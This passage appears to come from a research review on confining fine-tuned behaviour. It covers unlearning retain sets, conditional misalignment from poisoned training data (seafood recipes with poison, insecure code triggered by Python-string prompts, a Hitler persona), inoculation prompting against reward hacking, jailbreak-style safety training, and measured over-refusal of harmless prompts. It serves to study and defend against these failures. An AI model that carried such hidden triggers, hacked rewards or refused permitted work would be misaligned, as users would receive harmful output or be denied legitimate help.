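The overall correlation is hard to interpret because it pools tasks with very different scales. Supervised training on the arithmetic game gave divergences of about 800 to 1,250, compared with 3 to 61 on the other two tasks. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a stronger exception, in which the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than the supervised model despite a larger KL divergence. A large shift on the new task is a useful warning sign, but these exceptions suggest that it doesn't determine forgetting by itself.

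Chen and colleagues also found that supervised training on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it. This doesn't count against replaying the starting model's answers as negatives, because Chen and colleagues used such answers to teach the new task, whereas replay uses them where the model's behavior should stay the same.

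Less forgetting doesn't guarantee containment either. OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality with reinforcement learning, and the goblins still spread.

### Unlearning as the mirror case

Machine unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private details about a person. The trained behavior here is *not* knowing something. The positive examples are the *forget set*, and the negatives are the *retain set*, which is material the model should still know. The behavior leaks when the model also loses facts that nobody wanted to remove.

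According to Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, most unlearning methods based on fine-tuning minimize some version of

$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The minus sign in the objective trains the model to get worse at predicting the forget set. The loss on that set can grow without limit, so training has no natural stopping point, and the retain set has to protect everything else the model does. Ideally, the retain set would include all the other training data, but storage, privacy and access often rule that out. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) instead combines general text from Wikipedia with material closely related to the forget set, such as harmless academic texts when the target is dangerous knowledge.

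General tests can miss severe damage near the forgotten material. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, removed hazardous knowledge from a model and then asked it harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, both on their own and with text related to the removed subject nearby. The earlier methods RMU and RMU-LAT disrupt the model's internal representation of the forgotten material, while RA² moves that representation toward those of retained text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

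| Harmless questions | RMU | RMU-LAT | RA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked normally | 56.4 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| With related text inserted | 51.5 | 46.5 | 55.7 |
| After a question about hazardous knowledge | 29.4 | 24.6 | 43.0 |
| After a harmful-sounding biology cue | 50.0 | 42.2 | 56.2 |

Guessing would give about 25%, so under the two earlier methods the model lost almost all of its ability when a hazardous question came first. In one example, the RMU model named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced gibberish when the same question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity.

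This makes it harder to say how small a retain set can be. When Ling and colleagues cut the retain text from 500 examples to 25, the MMLU score stayed about level, but that score also didn't reflect the damage shown in the table. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of close neighbors instead and got better results with 40 than with 10, 20 or 80. Its method leaves the deployed model unchanged and trains two small assistant models, one on the forget set and its neighbors and the other on the neighbors alone. It then subtracts the first assistant's predictions from the deployed model's output and adds back the second's. The best number may therefore be different when the neighbors are ordinary training data.

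### Neighbors or random text

Neighbors protect related knowledge somewhat better than random text does, but the measured advantage can be small. When *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced neighbors with general Wikipedia text, scores on neighboring knowledge fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another. Scores on the forget set changed even less.

Sentence structure may be a better basis than subject for choosing neighbors. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that unlearning did the most damage to questions with the same sentence structure as the forget set. If a model unlearns "When was Benedetto Varchi born?", it may also get worse at "When was Donald Trump born?" Using such questions as the retain set protected them, and it protected other kinds of knowledge at least as well as other retain sets did. The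 shared structure is a shortcut like those in the counterexample experiments, and these questions directly contradict it.

Bushipaka and colleagues recommend mixing several kinds of neighbor in the retain set. They removed facts about 20 little-known people from Llama 3.1 8B, using 98 forget examples and a pool of 1,801 retain examples. Using only one kind of neighbor, such as places connected to a person or other people in the same profession, gave a worse balance between forgetting and retention than combining them. They also conclude that the common practice of using one retain example per forget example works poorly. But their alternative cycles through all 1,801 retain examples and repeats each forget example about 18 times, so the comparison changes the amount of unlearning as well as the amount of negative data.

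Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a dataset called SUITE, whose retain questions are graded by their distance from the forgotten subject. When that subject is the 1986 Challenger disaster, for example, the closest questions cover other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. More distant ones cover the Columbia shuttle, other accidents and other space missions. Some questions share only sentence structure with the forgotten material, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters, and others share only a word, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench.

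Researchers first trained Llama-3.2-3B on a simpler dataset that had related topics but none of the closest, same-structure or same-word questions. The original model answered 44% of the closest questions correctly, but after unlearning with each of six methods, it scored between 0% and 16%. With one method, RMU, the model reacted to every capitalized "Challenger" and ignored the word in lowercase. Training on SUITE instead raised average accuracy on retained questions for five of the six methods. The largest improvement was from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. SUITE also added new forget questions, so the retain set may not explain all of the improvement.

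Peleg and colleagues noticed more damage from methods that trained on the correct answers to retain questions than from methods that matched the original model's predictions. The KL penalty had a similar advantage in the Verilog experiment. Even with Peleg and colleagues' own method, which matches those predictions, the model lost the most accuracy on the closest questions.

Some facts are too entangled for a retain set to separate easily. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that when a model had learned the facts to remove and the facts to keep from the same passage, unlearning removed both at a similar rate. *SHRED* (2026) describes a method that, within each passage, lowers the probability of tokens that carry specific information, such as a name or date, and keeps the original predictions for the surrounding words. Those words serve as the negative data,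 so the method needs no separate retain set.

However, the original model's answers are not always the right target. Cong and colleagues point out that ideal unlearning would reproduce a model that had never seen the forget set, and such a model might still, for other reasons, give an answer that unlearning suppresses. If that model would give the answer 30% of the time and unlearning lowers the rate to 1%, the unlearned model is off by at least 29 percentage points on that question. Some of the original model's confidence in a retained answer may also come from the forgotten data, and replay would preserve that confidence.

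### Locality in knowledge editing

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained model, and it needs the same kind of boundary. A *locality* test asks questions that the edit should not affect and counts how often the answer stays the same:

$$\text{locality}=\Pr_{x\in O}\big[f_{\text{edited}}(x)=f_{\text{original}}(x)\big]$$

where $O$ is the set of questions outside the scope of the edit. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it places the Louvre in Lyon. The Musée d'Orsay should still be in Paris, which makes a question about it a near miss. But the city where the *Mona Lisa* hangs should change, because that follows from the edit. A developer who picked negatives only by their similarity to the edited fact could include the *Mona Lisa* by mistake and teach the model to contradict itself.

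Locality scores depend on the choice of $O$, just as false activation rates depend on the choice of test prompts. If $O$ contains only unrelated questions, an edit that makes the model place every Paris museum in Lyon can still score close to 100%. The score also compares the edited model's answers with the original model's rather than with the correct answers, so an old mistake that survives the edit counts as a success.

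## When the model learns the wrong boundary

Negative examples show a model where a behavior should stop only through their differences from the positives, and there are usually several. Suppose the positives are programming requests answered with insecure code and the negatives are ordinary chats. They differ in what the user requests, but also in subject, format and style, so the data fit both "misbehave when the user asks for a program" and "misbehave when anything in the prompt looks like code." A model that learns the second, looser rule will pass a test made of ordinary questions but still misbehave whenever a prompt looks like code. Misalignment that appears only with such cues is called *conditional misalignment*. Saxena's formatting instruction confined bad medical advice in much the same way, but in this example nobody chose the cue.

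The simple model from earlier shows how two cues share the work. Suppose every positive example contains both cues, which register inside the model with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the ordinary negatives contain neither. The negatives hold the general shift $s$ near zero, so the cues have to supply the whole rise $z$ in the log-odds between them. Gradient descent moves each cue's number in proportion to its strength, so cue $i$ supplies

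$$z_i=\frac{a_i^2}{a_1^2+a_2^2}\,z$$

Suppose the intended cue, a request for a program, has strength 1 and the code format has strength 2. If training raises the behavior from 0.1% to 60% when both are present, the format alone produces it 26% of the time and the request alone only 0.4%. Adding more ordinary chats doesn't help because they contain neither cue, so training on them doesn't change the effect of either one. These figures are illustrative, but some real experiments show much the same pattern.

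### Poisoned fish and Python strings

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and all other recipes were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The researchers then asked the models eight general questions, each in an ordinary and a sea-themed version.

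With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner party. With 100 answers per question, the lowest rate may represent only one or two answers.

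The safe recipes were good negatives in one respect, since they had the same format and purpose as the poisonous ones. They covered only one side of the boundary, though:

| | User asks for a recipe | User asks for something else |
|---|---|---|
| Fish or the sea | Poisonous answers | No examples |
| Other subjects | Safe answers | No examples |

The fishing trip belongs in the top right cell, where nothing in the training data contradicts the rule "misbehave when fish come up." The misalignment wasn't completely confined to the subject either. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes, and it gave more as the share rose.

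Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary chats. They tested the models with no system prompt and with one that told them to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions.

| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, Python string | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, Python string |
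|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Training data with 20% insecure code has four chats for every insecure example, while data with 90% has one chat for every nine. This 36-fold difference hardly affected GPT-4o with either prompt. One chat for every nine insecure examples was enough to prevent misalignment on the standard test, but in the Python format, more than a fifth of the answers were misaligned even with four chats for every insecure example. Some misalignment remained in that format with only 5% insecure code, or 19 chats for every insecure example.

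Besides insecure code, the answers in Python format included the usual range of emergent misalignment, such as harmful advice and extreme views on unrelated subjects. Other coding cues also raised misalignment. Embedding a question in the code of a web application raised it a lot, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it moderately.

The averages hide a lot of variation between questions. For some questions, misalignment in the Python format rose steadily with the share of insecure code. For others it appeared suddenly above some share, or peaked in the middle and then fell. The researchers checked one of the uneven curves, from a question in which the user offers to grant the model a wish, by training six models at each of three shares. The 95% intervals for the high and low points did not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A developer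 who tests one question at two different mixtures could conclude that more bad data makes a model safer.

Training on chats *after* the insecure code worked much better than mixing them in. After 10,000 chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 0.1% of the time or less with no system prompt and 0.41% of the time in the Python format. The Python figure is roughly 10 answers out of 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none, so the cue still had some effect, but the rate was about fifty times lower than in the mixture with 20% insecure code. Like other repair data, the chats can also erase a behavior that the developer wants to keep.

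The right cue also changes the result of an earlier control experiment. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and found that misalignment rose from near zero to 7.1% when they put the general questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class. In GPT-4o, it reached only 0.3%.

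### Accidental boundaries in real training sets

These experiments used deliberately bad data, but ordinary training sets can produce similar mistakes. Developers assemble a chatbot's training data from many collections, each meant to teach one thing and each with its own typical wording and format. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced such mistakes in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples.

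About 250 of those examples correct a false claim about an invention. For example, the model learns to answer a user who asks when James Watt invented the airplane by saying that he didn't. The finished model also denies true claims in the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. These examples are less than 0.03% of the data. Nearly all the rest are in effect generic negatives, in which the model doesn't deny anything, but they didn't help because they seldom ask when somebody invented something.

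Murray and colleagues then retrained the model with different numbers of false claims to reject and true claims to accept. Training on fewer false claims or more true ones made it deny fewer true claims. It still rejected more than 90% of false claims in every run, so examples in the matching format moved the boundary without removing the wanted behavior.

They also tried putting examples in the finished model's prompt instead of the training data. Examples of true claims with correct answers reduced the false denials, but so did unrelated conversations and even examples of the model rejecting claims. Ten examples of rejections reduced the rate more than a single correct answer did, so the length of the added text seems to matter a great deal. This may be because the questions in the training data came without any earlier conversation, and a long prompt looks unlike them. Examples in the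 prompt are a useful patch, but a developer who tests only with long prompts could miss the problem.

Other mistakes in Tülu 3 had equally simple sources. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, 85% of them in one collection of coding problems, and the model sometimes writes code in response to formal language. In one collection of math problems, 23% of the prompts use LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other math collections. That collection also has a Python math library in 65% of its responses, though Tülu 3 can't run it. When the researchers added LaTeX to other math problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and got more answers wrong. This habit remained after later reinforcement learning on math. Larger versions of the model, with up to 405 billion parameters, also showed accidental habits like these.

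Commercial models from 2025 made similar errors. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In a test of different wordings, it always rejected "Is 2+5=7?" but never rejected "Can 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues found these errors with an automated search for failures, which doesn't show how often users encounter them. The cause is less certain than in Tülu 3 because the training data for these models isn't public.

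### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* creates this kind of boundary on purpose, for training data that teach an unwanted habit along with something useful. The developer asks for the habit in every training prompt, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. In an example from Anthropic, the training data are coding answers that cheat on the test cases. Every training prompt tells the model to cheat, and without that instruction the trained model writes proper solutions. The instruction marks the context where the cheating should stay, and the data contain no negative examples.

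The method can separate two habits that always occur together in the training data. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on capitalized Spanish with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish," it later answered in English but still used capitals, presumably because the instruction accounted for the Spanish.

The evidence that inoculation lowers misalignment under ordinary prompts is fairly strong. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, it reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Anthropic has used it in training Claude, and according to *Conditional misalignment*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that it reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. Inoculation works less well when the model has to learn a better response instead of dropping a bad one. *Why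 Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested it on users' false claims about greatest common divisors, and the inoculated models rarely gave a genuine correction.

### Which prompts bring the behavior back

The training prompt usually brings back the unwanted behavior, and other prompts often do too. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of harmful advice under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." On average, the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

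Results from a prompt that requests harmful behavior are hard to interpret, since a model might obey it without any special training. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also tried innocent prompts on GPT-4.1, which they had trained on insecure code under the same "evil" prompt. The prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers. The innocent prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

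In another experiment, researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona, using the dataset described earlier in which a formatting instruction marks the facts about Hitler. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of responses when the formatting instruction was present. The researchers trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." One failed to suppress the persona, and the researchers left it out of the later analysis. Most of the others almost never called themselves Hitler without the system prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time with it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters," also brought the persona back in many responses.

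The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate of the persona to as much as 90% in some inoculated models. But it also raised the rate to 69% in models trained without inoculation. This makes it a weaker example, since the prompt may call up the persona for reasons unrelated to inoculation. The choice of inoculation prompt also made a large difference. When the training prompt asked for the kind of answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given, the trained model never showed the persona without a prompt, and showed it only with close paraphrases of the training prompt.

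Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to which prompts are dangerous. Kwon and colleagues compared it with similarity inside the model. For each candidate system prompt $t$, they recorded the activations $h(q,t)$ at the last token before the response to a question $q$, and compared them with the average $\mu$ over the training examples:

$$\text{similarity}(t)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos\big(h(q,t),\,\mu\big)$$

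The more similar the activations, the more often the prompt brought the misalignment back. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in one twice that size. For the similarity of the prompts' texts, measured by a separate language model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. In a second test, where the unwanted habit was writing in capitals, activation similarity was an even better predictor (0.90 and 0.92), but text similarity was not a useful predictor (−0.24 and −0.19). These correlations cover two behaviors in one family of models, and nobody has shown that changing the activations would change the behavior. Still, they suggest that a developer who has the training data could rank many possible prompts with little compute before sampling any answers.

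In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), paraphrasing prompts that resembled the training data lowered misalignment but did not remove it, so the models had learned to respond to more than specific words. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) attaches unwanted behavior to an invented token. Models often still gave misaligned answers when the token was replaced with an English synonym or the prompt was negated, though the strength of this effect varied widely between training runs.

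The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for them and told the model to be truthful about everything else. Under that prompt, the original model gave almost no misaligned answers. The share rose to 21.6% after training on wrong answers written by another model, and to 11.6% after training on the model's own wrong answers. Training on its own answers also prevented misalignment under similar and opposite prompts. Switching to self-written answers helped a DeepSeek model too, but not Qwen3-32B.

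Including the model's reasoning in the training answers seems to help too. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% with reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same answers. It had reached 18.4% after training on answers that Qwen3-32B produced without reasoning, so keeping the reasoning explains only a small part of the fall to 3.1%. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, with reasoning, which may explain why their results were so good. They also tested without the inoculation prompt, so their figure doesn't measure misalignment when the prompt is present.

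A behavior that appears only under unusual prompts is still better than one that appears everywhere, and inoculation sometimes helps even under the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, part of the protection remained when that prompt was present. But with the Hitler persona, inoculation raised the rate under the training prompt from 31% to nearly 100%. Whether inoculation is worthwhile depends on how often users will write prompts like the training prompt.

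### The objection about changed prompts

The benefit of inoculation is hard to measure because an ordinary model is usually trained and tested under the same prompt, while an inoculated model is trained under one prompt and tested under another. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke argue that this change accounts for part of the improvement. Their evidence includes the mixed results with irrelevant training prompts, described earlier. They also found that emergent misalignment fell substantially when they trained a Qwen model under its default system prompt and tested it under "You are a helpful assistant," although neither prompt mentions bad behavior.

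Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed both the wanted and the unwanted habit, and varying the prompts' wording usually brought both back. If inoculation worked only by explaining the unwanted habit, it should not affect the wanted one.

They also describe a problem with prompts that ask for exactly what the training data contain, such as an instruction to give harmful medical advice placed before examples of such advice. Because the model can then produce the target answers almost from the start, it learns very little from training, good or bad, and misalignment stays low as a result.

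The objection doesn't explain all of the improvement. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, prompts that asked for the trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, although both kinds of prompt changed between training and testing. Riché and Warncke themselves think inoculation mostly has a real effect when it works well. But a study without a placebo prompt can't show how much of its improvement is real.

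### Inoculation adapters

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a removable part of the model. They first train a LoRA adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. These data can come from an unrelated source. They then attach this adapter, freeze it, and train a new adapter on the data that contain both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Because the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the new one to learn it. Afterward they discard the first adapter and keep the new one.

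Inoculation adapters answer the objection about changed prompts fairly directly, because the system prompt can stay the same in training and testing. They should also leave fewer triggers, since no prompt can reattach a discarded adapter. They also work for behavior that a prompt can't elicit. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on French text encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not write when asked. With inoculation adapters, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher, but inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher.

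In three setups where inoculation prompting created accidental triggers, Riché and colleagues tested prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. All four kinds brought back the unwanted trait in models trained with inoculation prompting, but none raised it above the original model's level in models trained with the basic adapter. An automated search for harmful conversations also found no new triggers, though the researchers call this weak evidence.

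The basic adapter also preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting. A version with learned gates, which set how strongly the adapter applies to each piece of text, preserved more but left some weak triggers. The version that preserved the most left clearly visible triggers, although these were much weaker than after inoculation prompting. Across all nine setups, the adapters had the best average tradeoff between the two traits, but the confidence intervals are too wide to say by how much.

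A control experiment suggests that removing the adapter can have a side effect similar to changing the prompt. An adapter with random weights gave no protection, as expected. But an adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, perhaps because the model had learned to associate both with the adapter's presence. The adapter for the unwanted trait still suppressed that trait significantly better, so the adapter's content matters.

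### Matching the negatives to the positives

These failures suggest that negatives should match the positives in everything except the feature that is supposed to matter. Mentions of network security are a perfect cue if they appear in all of the positives and none of the negatives, but they predict nothing if they are equally common in both. In the simple model, a negative that contains the code format but not the request for a program reduces the format's contribution, so the request has to supply more of the rise.

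*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) describes datasets in which people make only the edits needed to change a document's correct label. Classifiers trained on both the original and edited versions seem to rely less on irrelevant words. The harmless rewrites that Xue and colleagues made from harmful requests apply the same idea to refusal.

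Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, tested the rule most directly for emergent misalignment. They divided each prompt into the situation the user describes and the request that follows. In the 5,400 examples of bad security advice, both parts of every prompt are about security, while neither part is in the generic negatives. A model can therefore learn to misbehave whenever the user's situation involves security, whatever the request.

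The method takes the opening sentences of prompts in the harmful data, up to the first request, and attaches them to copies of ordinary questions, leaving the answers unchanged. For example, a copy might begin with a sentence about running an office network and then ask for a banana bread recipe. The developer doesn't have to label anything or know that the data are harmful. The main experiment added 1,080 negatives to the 5,400 harmful examples, and half of the negatives were such copies.

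They then asked Qwen2.5-7B general questions, each preceded by a sentence about the user's situation, such as one involving security. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned.

| Negatives added to the harmful data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Generic only | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half plain copies | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
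| Half copies with a sentence from everyday chats | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Half copies with a sentence from the harmful data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

When the question lacked the extra sentence, generic negatives alone reduced misalignment to between 1.9% and 5.6%, so a standard test would have shown little difference between the methods. The matched copies also left the narrow behavior in place, and the models still gave bad advice in 93% to 99% of their answers to new questions in the training domain.

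The table also supports using generic negatives, which lowered misalignment by 17 to 45 percentage points even when the cue was present. The true benefit may be smaller, because the calculation excludes incoherent answers. These made up about 40% of the answers from models without any defense, so excluding them inflates the top row. But a developer who can't write matched negatives still gains something from generic ones.

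Sentences from everyday chats produced about three quarters of the improvement over plain copies, even though they didn't mention security, law or medicine. The matching rule alone doesn't explain this. Perhaps these copies taught the model to base its behavior on the request instead of the sentence before it, whatever its subject. If so, a developer doesn't have to guess every subject that could become a cue, as long as the negatives have the same structure as the positives.

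Training may need few exact matches when it includes other negatives of the same shape. In another version, Mai and Kaczér mixed 600 harmful examples into 5,400 ordinary chats, and only 31 to 77 of the 600 copies carried a sentence from a harmful prompt. Misalignment after a cue still fell to 2.0–4.1%, compared with 7.5–18.3% with generic negatives.

So far, this test covers one 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA training and one amount of added data. The test cues were also the same kind of sentence that the copies contained. Such copies wouldn't protect against a cue in the system prompt or the answer format unless the training prompts happened to include it. The Python string is one such cue, but the insecure-code data produced too little misalignment in this model for a useful test.

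The true claims about inventions in Tülu 3 also support the rule, in a case where the unwanted behavior was harmless. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies the rule to inoculation prompting. After the usual training, it adds the inoculation prompt back and trains the model to respond as it does without it, so the negatives contain the cue that would otherwise trigger the behavior.

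Matching can also go wrong when the intended context has more than one part. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) proves, for a simple linear classifier, that editing only some of the relevant features can be worse than adding no edited examples at all. The classifier treats the unedited features as irrelevant because they are the same in both versions. In the recipe data, the poison should appear only when the user wants a recipe and the dish contains fish. If every negative were a conversation about fish without a recipe, the model could learn to include poison whenever a user asks for a recipe. The developer needs those conversations to protect the bored user on the fishing trip, but also has to keep the safe chicken recipes in the data.

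## Finding useful counterexamples and deciding when to stop

Developers can match negatives to positives only on the cues they think of, but testing the trained model can reveal others. The usual procedure is to train the model, test it on prompts outside the intended context, and collect the prompts that trigger the behavior. The developer then pairs each prompt with the answer the model should have given, adds the pairs to the training data as negatives, and trains again.

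### Collecting failures in rounds

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) describes an early version of this loop for a classifier that detects offensive messages. In each of three rounds, people wrote 1,000 messages meant to fool the current classifier. The next classifier trained on the original data and the messages from every round so far. Messages collected without the goal of fooling a classifier contained more words from a list of offensive terms than these did, so a classifier trained on them could rely more on single words.

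In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected training data over 20 rounds for the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. In each round, one group of workers wrote 550 sentences without seeing a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. By the end, training on the data written to fool the retrained model led to 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than training on the data written without a model. But the data written without a model gave the best results for the first four rounds, which suggests starting with a broad set of negatives and looking for failures afterward.

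Some of the benefit was specific to the model that the workers tried to fool. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model on the same data, it made only about 16% fewer errors. The advantage also disappeared on tests with other source texts, including HANS. Failures from one model can therefore help a later one, but the later model still needs to be probed.

More rounds don't always help. In *LoopTool* (2025), which applies a similar loop to models that call software tools, accuracy leveled off by the second round and declined after the third. Retraining on the failed examples alone was not enough to fix them, and adding new, similar examples worked better. Skipping the check for wrong labels significantly lowered accuracy.

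In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly attacked four models and trained them on the successful attacks. They accepted an update only if it made attacks less successful and kept both compliance with harmless requests and instruction following close to the original model's level. Comparing with the previous round would have allowed a small loss in every round. The loop stopped when no further candidate update met all the conditions, which happened after one accepted update for one model, two for two models and three for the last.

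### Why choosing examples can save so many

*Active learning* is the study of learners that choose which examples to have labeled. The standard case is learning a threshold on a line. Suppose we can order customer complaints by seriousness, and a model should apologize formally only above some cutoff. Complaints are plentiful, but labeling one requires a person to decide whether it calls for a formal apology. We want the model to be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of complaints.

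With randomly chosen complaints, this takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels, because one of them has to land close to the cutoff on each side. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, explains how a binary search does better. We collect about $1/\varepsilon$ complaints without labels, put them in order and ask about the middle one. The answer rules out half of the possible cutoffs, so we ask about the middle of what remains. After $k$ labels, the uncertain part is $2^{-k}$ of the line, and it is small enough when

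$$k \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

For an error of 0.1%, that is 10 labels instead of roughly 1,000.

The advantage disappears when the behavior belongs in a small pocket that could be anywhere. Dasgupta divides the line into $1/\varepsilon$ pockets of equal probability and supposes the right answer is "yes" in at most one of them. Each "no" then rules out only one pocket, so any method needs about $1/\varepsilon$ labels. Finding a pocket that covers 1% of prompts takes about 100 random tries, but once we have one prompt inside it, binary search quickly finds both edges.

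A leak that appears only with an unusual cue is one such pocket. Probing near known failures is a good way to learn how far a leak extends, but it may never find a separate leak that depends on a Python format. To find that leak, the developer needs a guess about the cue or a great many varied prompts.

People often disagree about the right answer for the examples closest to a boundary. This also reduces the saving from active learning, because one wrong label can send a binary search into the wrong half. According to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), active learning can still help when labels are noisy, in some cases even with pockets, but the number of labels may grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$ instead of as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

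The savings for language models have been much smaller than for the threshold. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained small models on math and logic problems. In each round they picked 1,000 problems and had a stronger model write similar ones. The best selection method matched the results of random picks with 25% to 50% less training data. Picking the problems on which the small model was least confident in its own answer needs less compute than having a stronger model grade the answers, and it generally did at least as well.

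Other comparisons found even less benefit. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found that random selection was consistently competitive with five methods that ranked examples by difficulty, and often beat them. It concludes that covering the range of examples matters more than their difficulty. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection when training models on preferences between their own answers.

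These experiments measured general performance, where the model learns something from most examples. But in containment, once leaks are rare, the model already answers most randomly chosen near misses normally and learns little from them. Choosing the near misses it still gets wrong should help more there, though none of these studies tested this.

### Mining the model's own errors

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) tested selection on refusals. It used 5,000 harmful prompts written as jailbreaks, with role-play or similar framing meant to get around safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each prompt 64 times, and three other models voted on whether each answer was harmful. A prompt's difficulty was the share of its 64 answers judged harmful.

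The 8B model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the prompts, always gave one to 5, and sometimes gave one to the other 2,388. Gupta and colleagues paired each of these 2,388 prompts with one of the model's own safe answers, then trained on either the hardest half or a random half. They repeated this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which sometimes gave harmful answers to 2,488 prompts.

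The positives are again safe answers to harmful prompts. For near misses, Gupta and colleagues paired harmless requests framed like jailbreaks with the model's own helpful answers. Some runs alternated positives and near misses one for one. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that led to a harmful answer, then the percentage of harmless jailbreak-like prompts that the model refused.

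| Training data | 8B: harmful / refused (%) | 3B: harmful / refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 / 22.4 | 20.1 / 14.3 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 / 83.8 | 1.1 / 90.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 / 78.6 | 0.9 / 91.4 |
| Hardest half and near misses | 5.1 / 49.0 | 3.4 / 66.2 |
| Random half and near misses | 7.9 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 52.4 |

The near misses removed much of the over-refusal, but even with one near miss per positive example, both models still refused more harmless prompts than before training. With near misses in the data, choosing the hardest harmful prompts made the models safer but increased their refusals of these harmless prompts by 14 to 19 percentage points. A developer might get a similar tradeoff by using random prompts and fewer near misses, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

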